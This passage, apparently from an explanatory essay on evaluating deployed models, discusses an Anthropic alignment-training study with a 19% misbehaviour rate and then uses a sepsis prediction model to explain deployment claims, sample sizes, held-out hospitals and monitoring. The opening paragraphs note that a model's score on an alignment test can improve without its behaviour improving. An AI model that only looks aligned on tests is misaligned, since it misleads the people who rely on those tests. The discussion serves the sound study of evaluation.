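A very different training set contained conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice. With 3 million tokens (word fragments) instead of about 85 million, it matched the best result on the original test, and the resulting model also did best on an older, broader assessment of alignment. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote them to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

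This is good evidence that a score on one test can improve for reasons that don't carry over. It is weaker evidence about behaviour in deployment, because the audits are artificial too and Anthropic was studying its own models. But the audits were separate from the training data, so they could reveal a failure that the original test no longer could.

### What a claim about deployment needs

A claim about a deployed system has to include the conditions it covers. For the second sepsis model, one could say that a threshold of 14 caught 60% of sepsis cases among adults at the University of Michigan between November 2024 and March 2025, and that 13% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The claim also has to include that the study excluded patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because the model gives no reliable score for them. These patients made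 up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught only about 42% of all cases there.

The figures in such a claim must come from labelled cases in actual use. The sample needn't be large. If a model is about 90% accurate, roughly 380 randomly chosen cases are enough to measure its accuracy to within three percentage points. If the model makes no errors on 300 such cases, its true error rate is probably below 1%. Rare conditions need their own sample, because a random sample of 380 car journeys may not include any construction closures.

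If the claim extends to places or times that the data don't cover, it also needs a test on natural shifts. The developer can hold back whole hospitals, cities or years and test the model on them. This is harder than a random split because everything that differs between two hospitals changes at once. Synthetic scores can't replace this test, since they often fail to predict which changes to a model will help under natural shifts, but they can help the developer choose what to hold back. For instance, if a simulated change in testing rates greatly worsens the model's performance, the held-back hospitals should include one that orders tests much more often.

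Finally, the system needs monitoring after launch. An input detector is easy to run continuously, but it would miss a move from world A to world B. Regular labelled samples can detect that change. About 250 cases are enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% four times out of five, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

Monitoring is harder when the model influences its own labels. An alert can prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a blood culture, and the definition of sepsis in the 2026 study depends partly on those orders. A false alarm can therefore become a recorded case of sepsis and make the model look more accurate. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version was introduced, which is reassuring, but they say the general problem has no standard solution. They could not test both versions silently because the hospitals relied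 on the alerts for patient care. Doctors could instead review a random sample of records without seeing the alerts, but the alerts may already have changed those patients' treatment.
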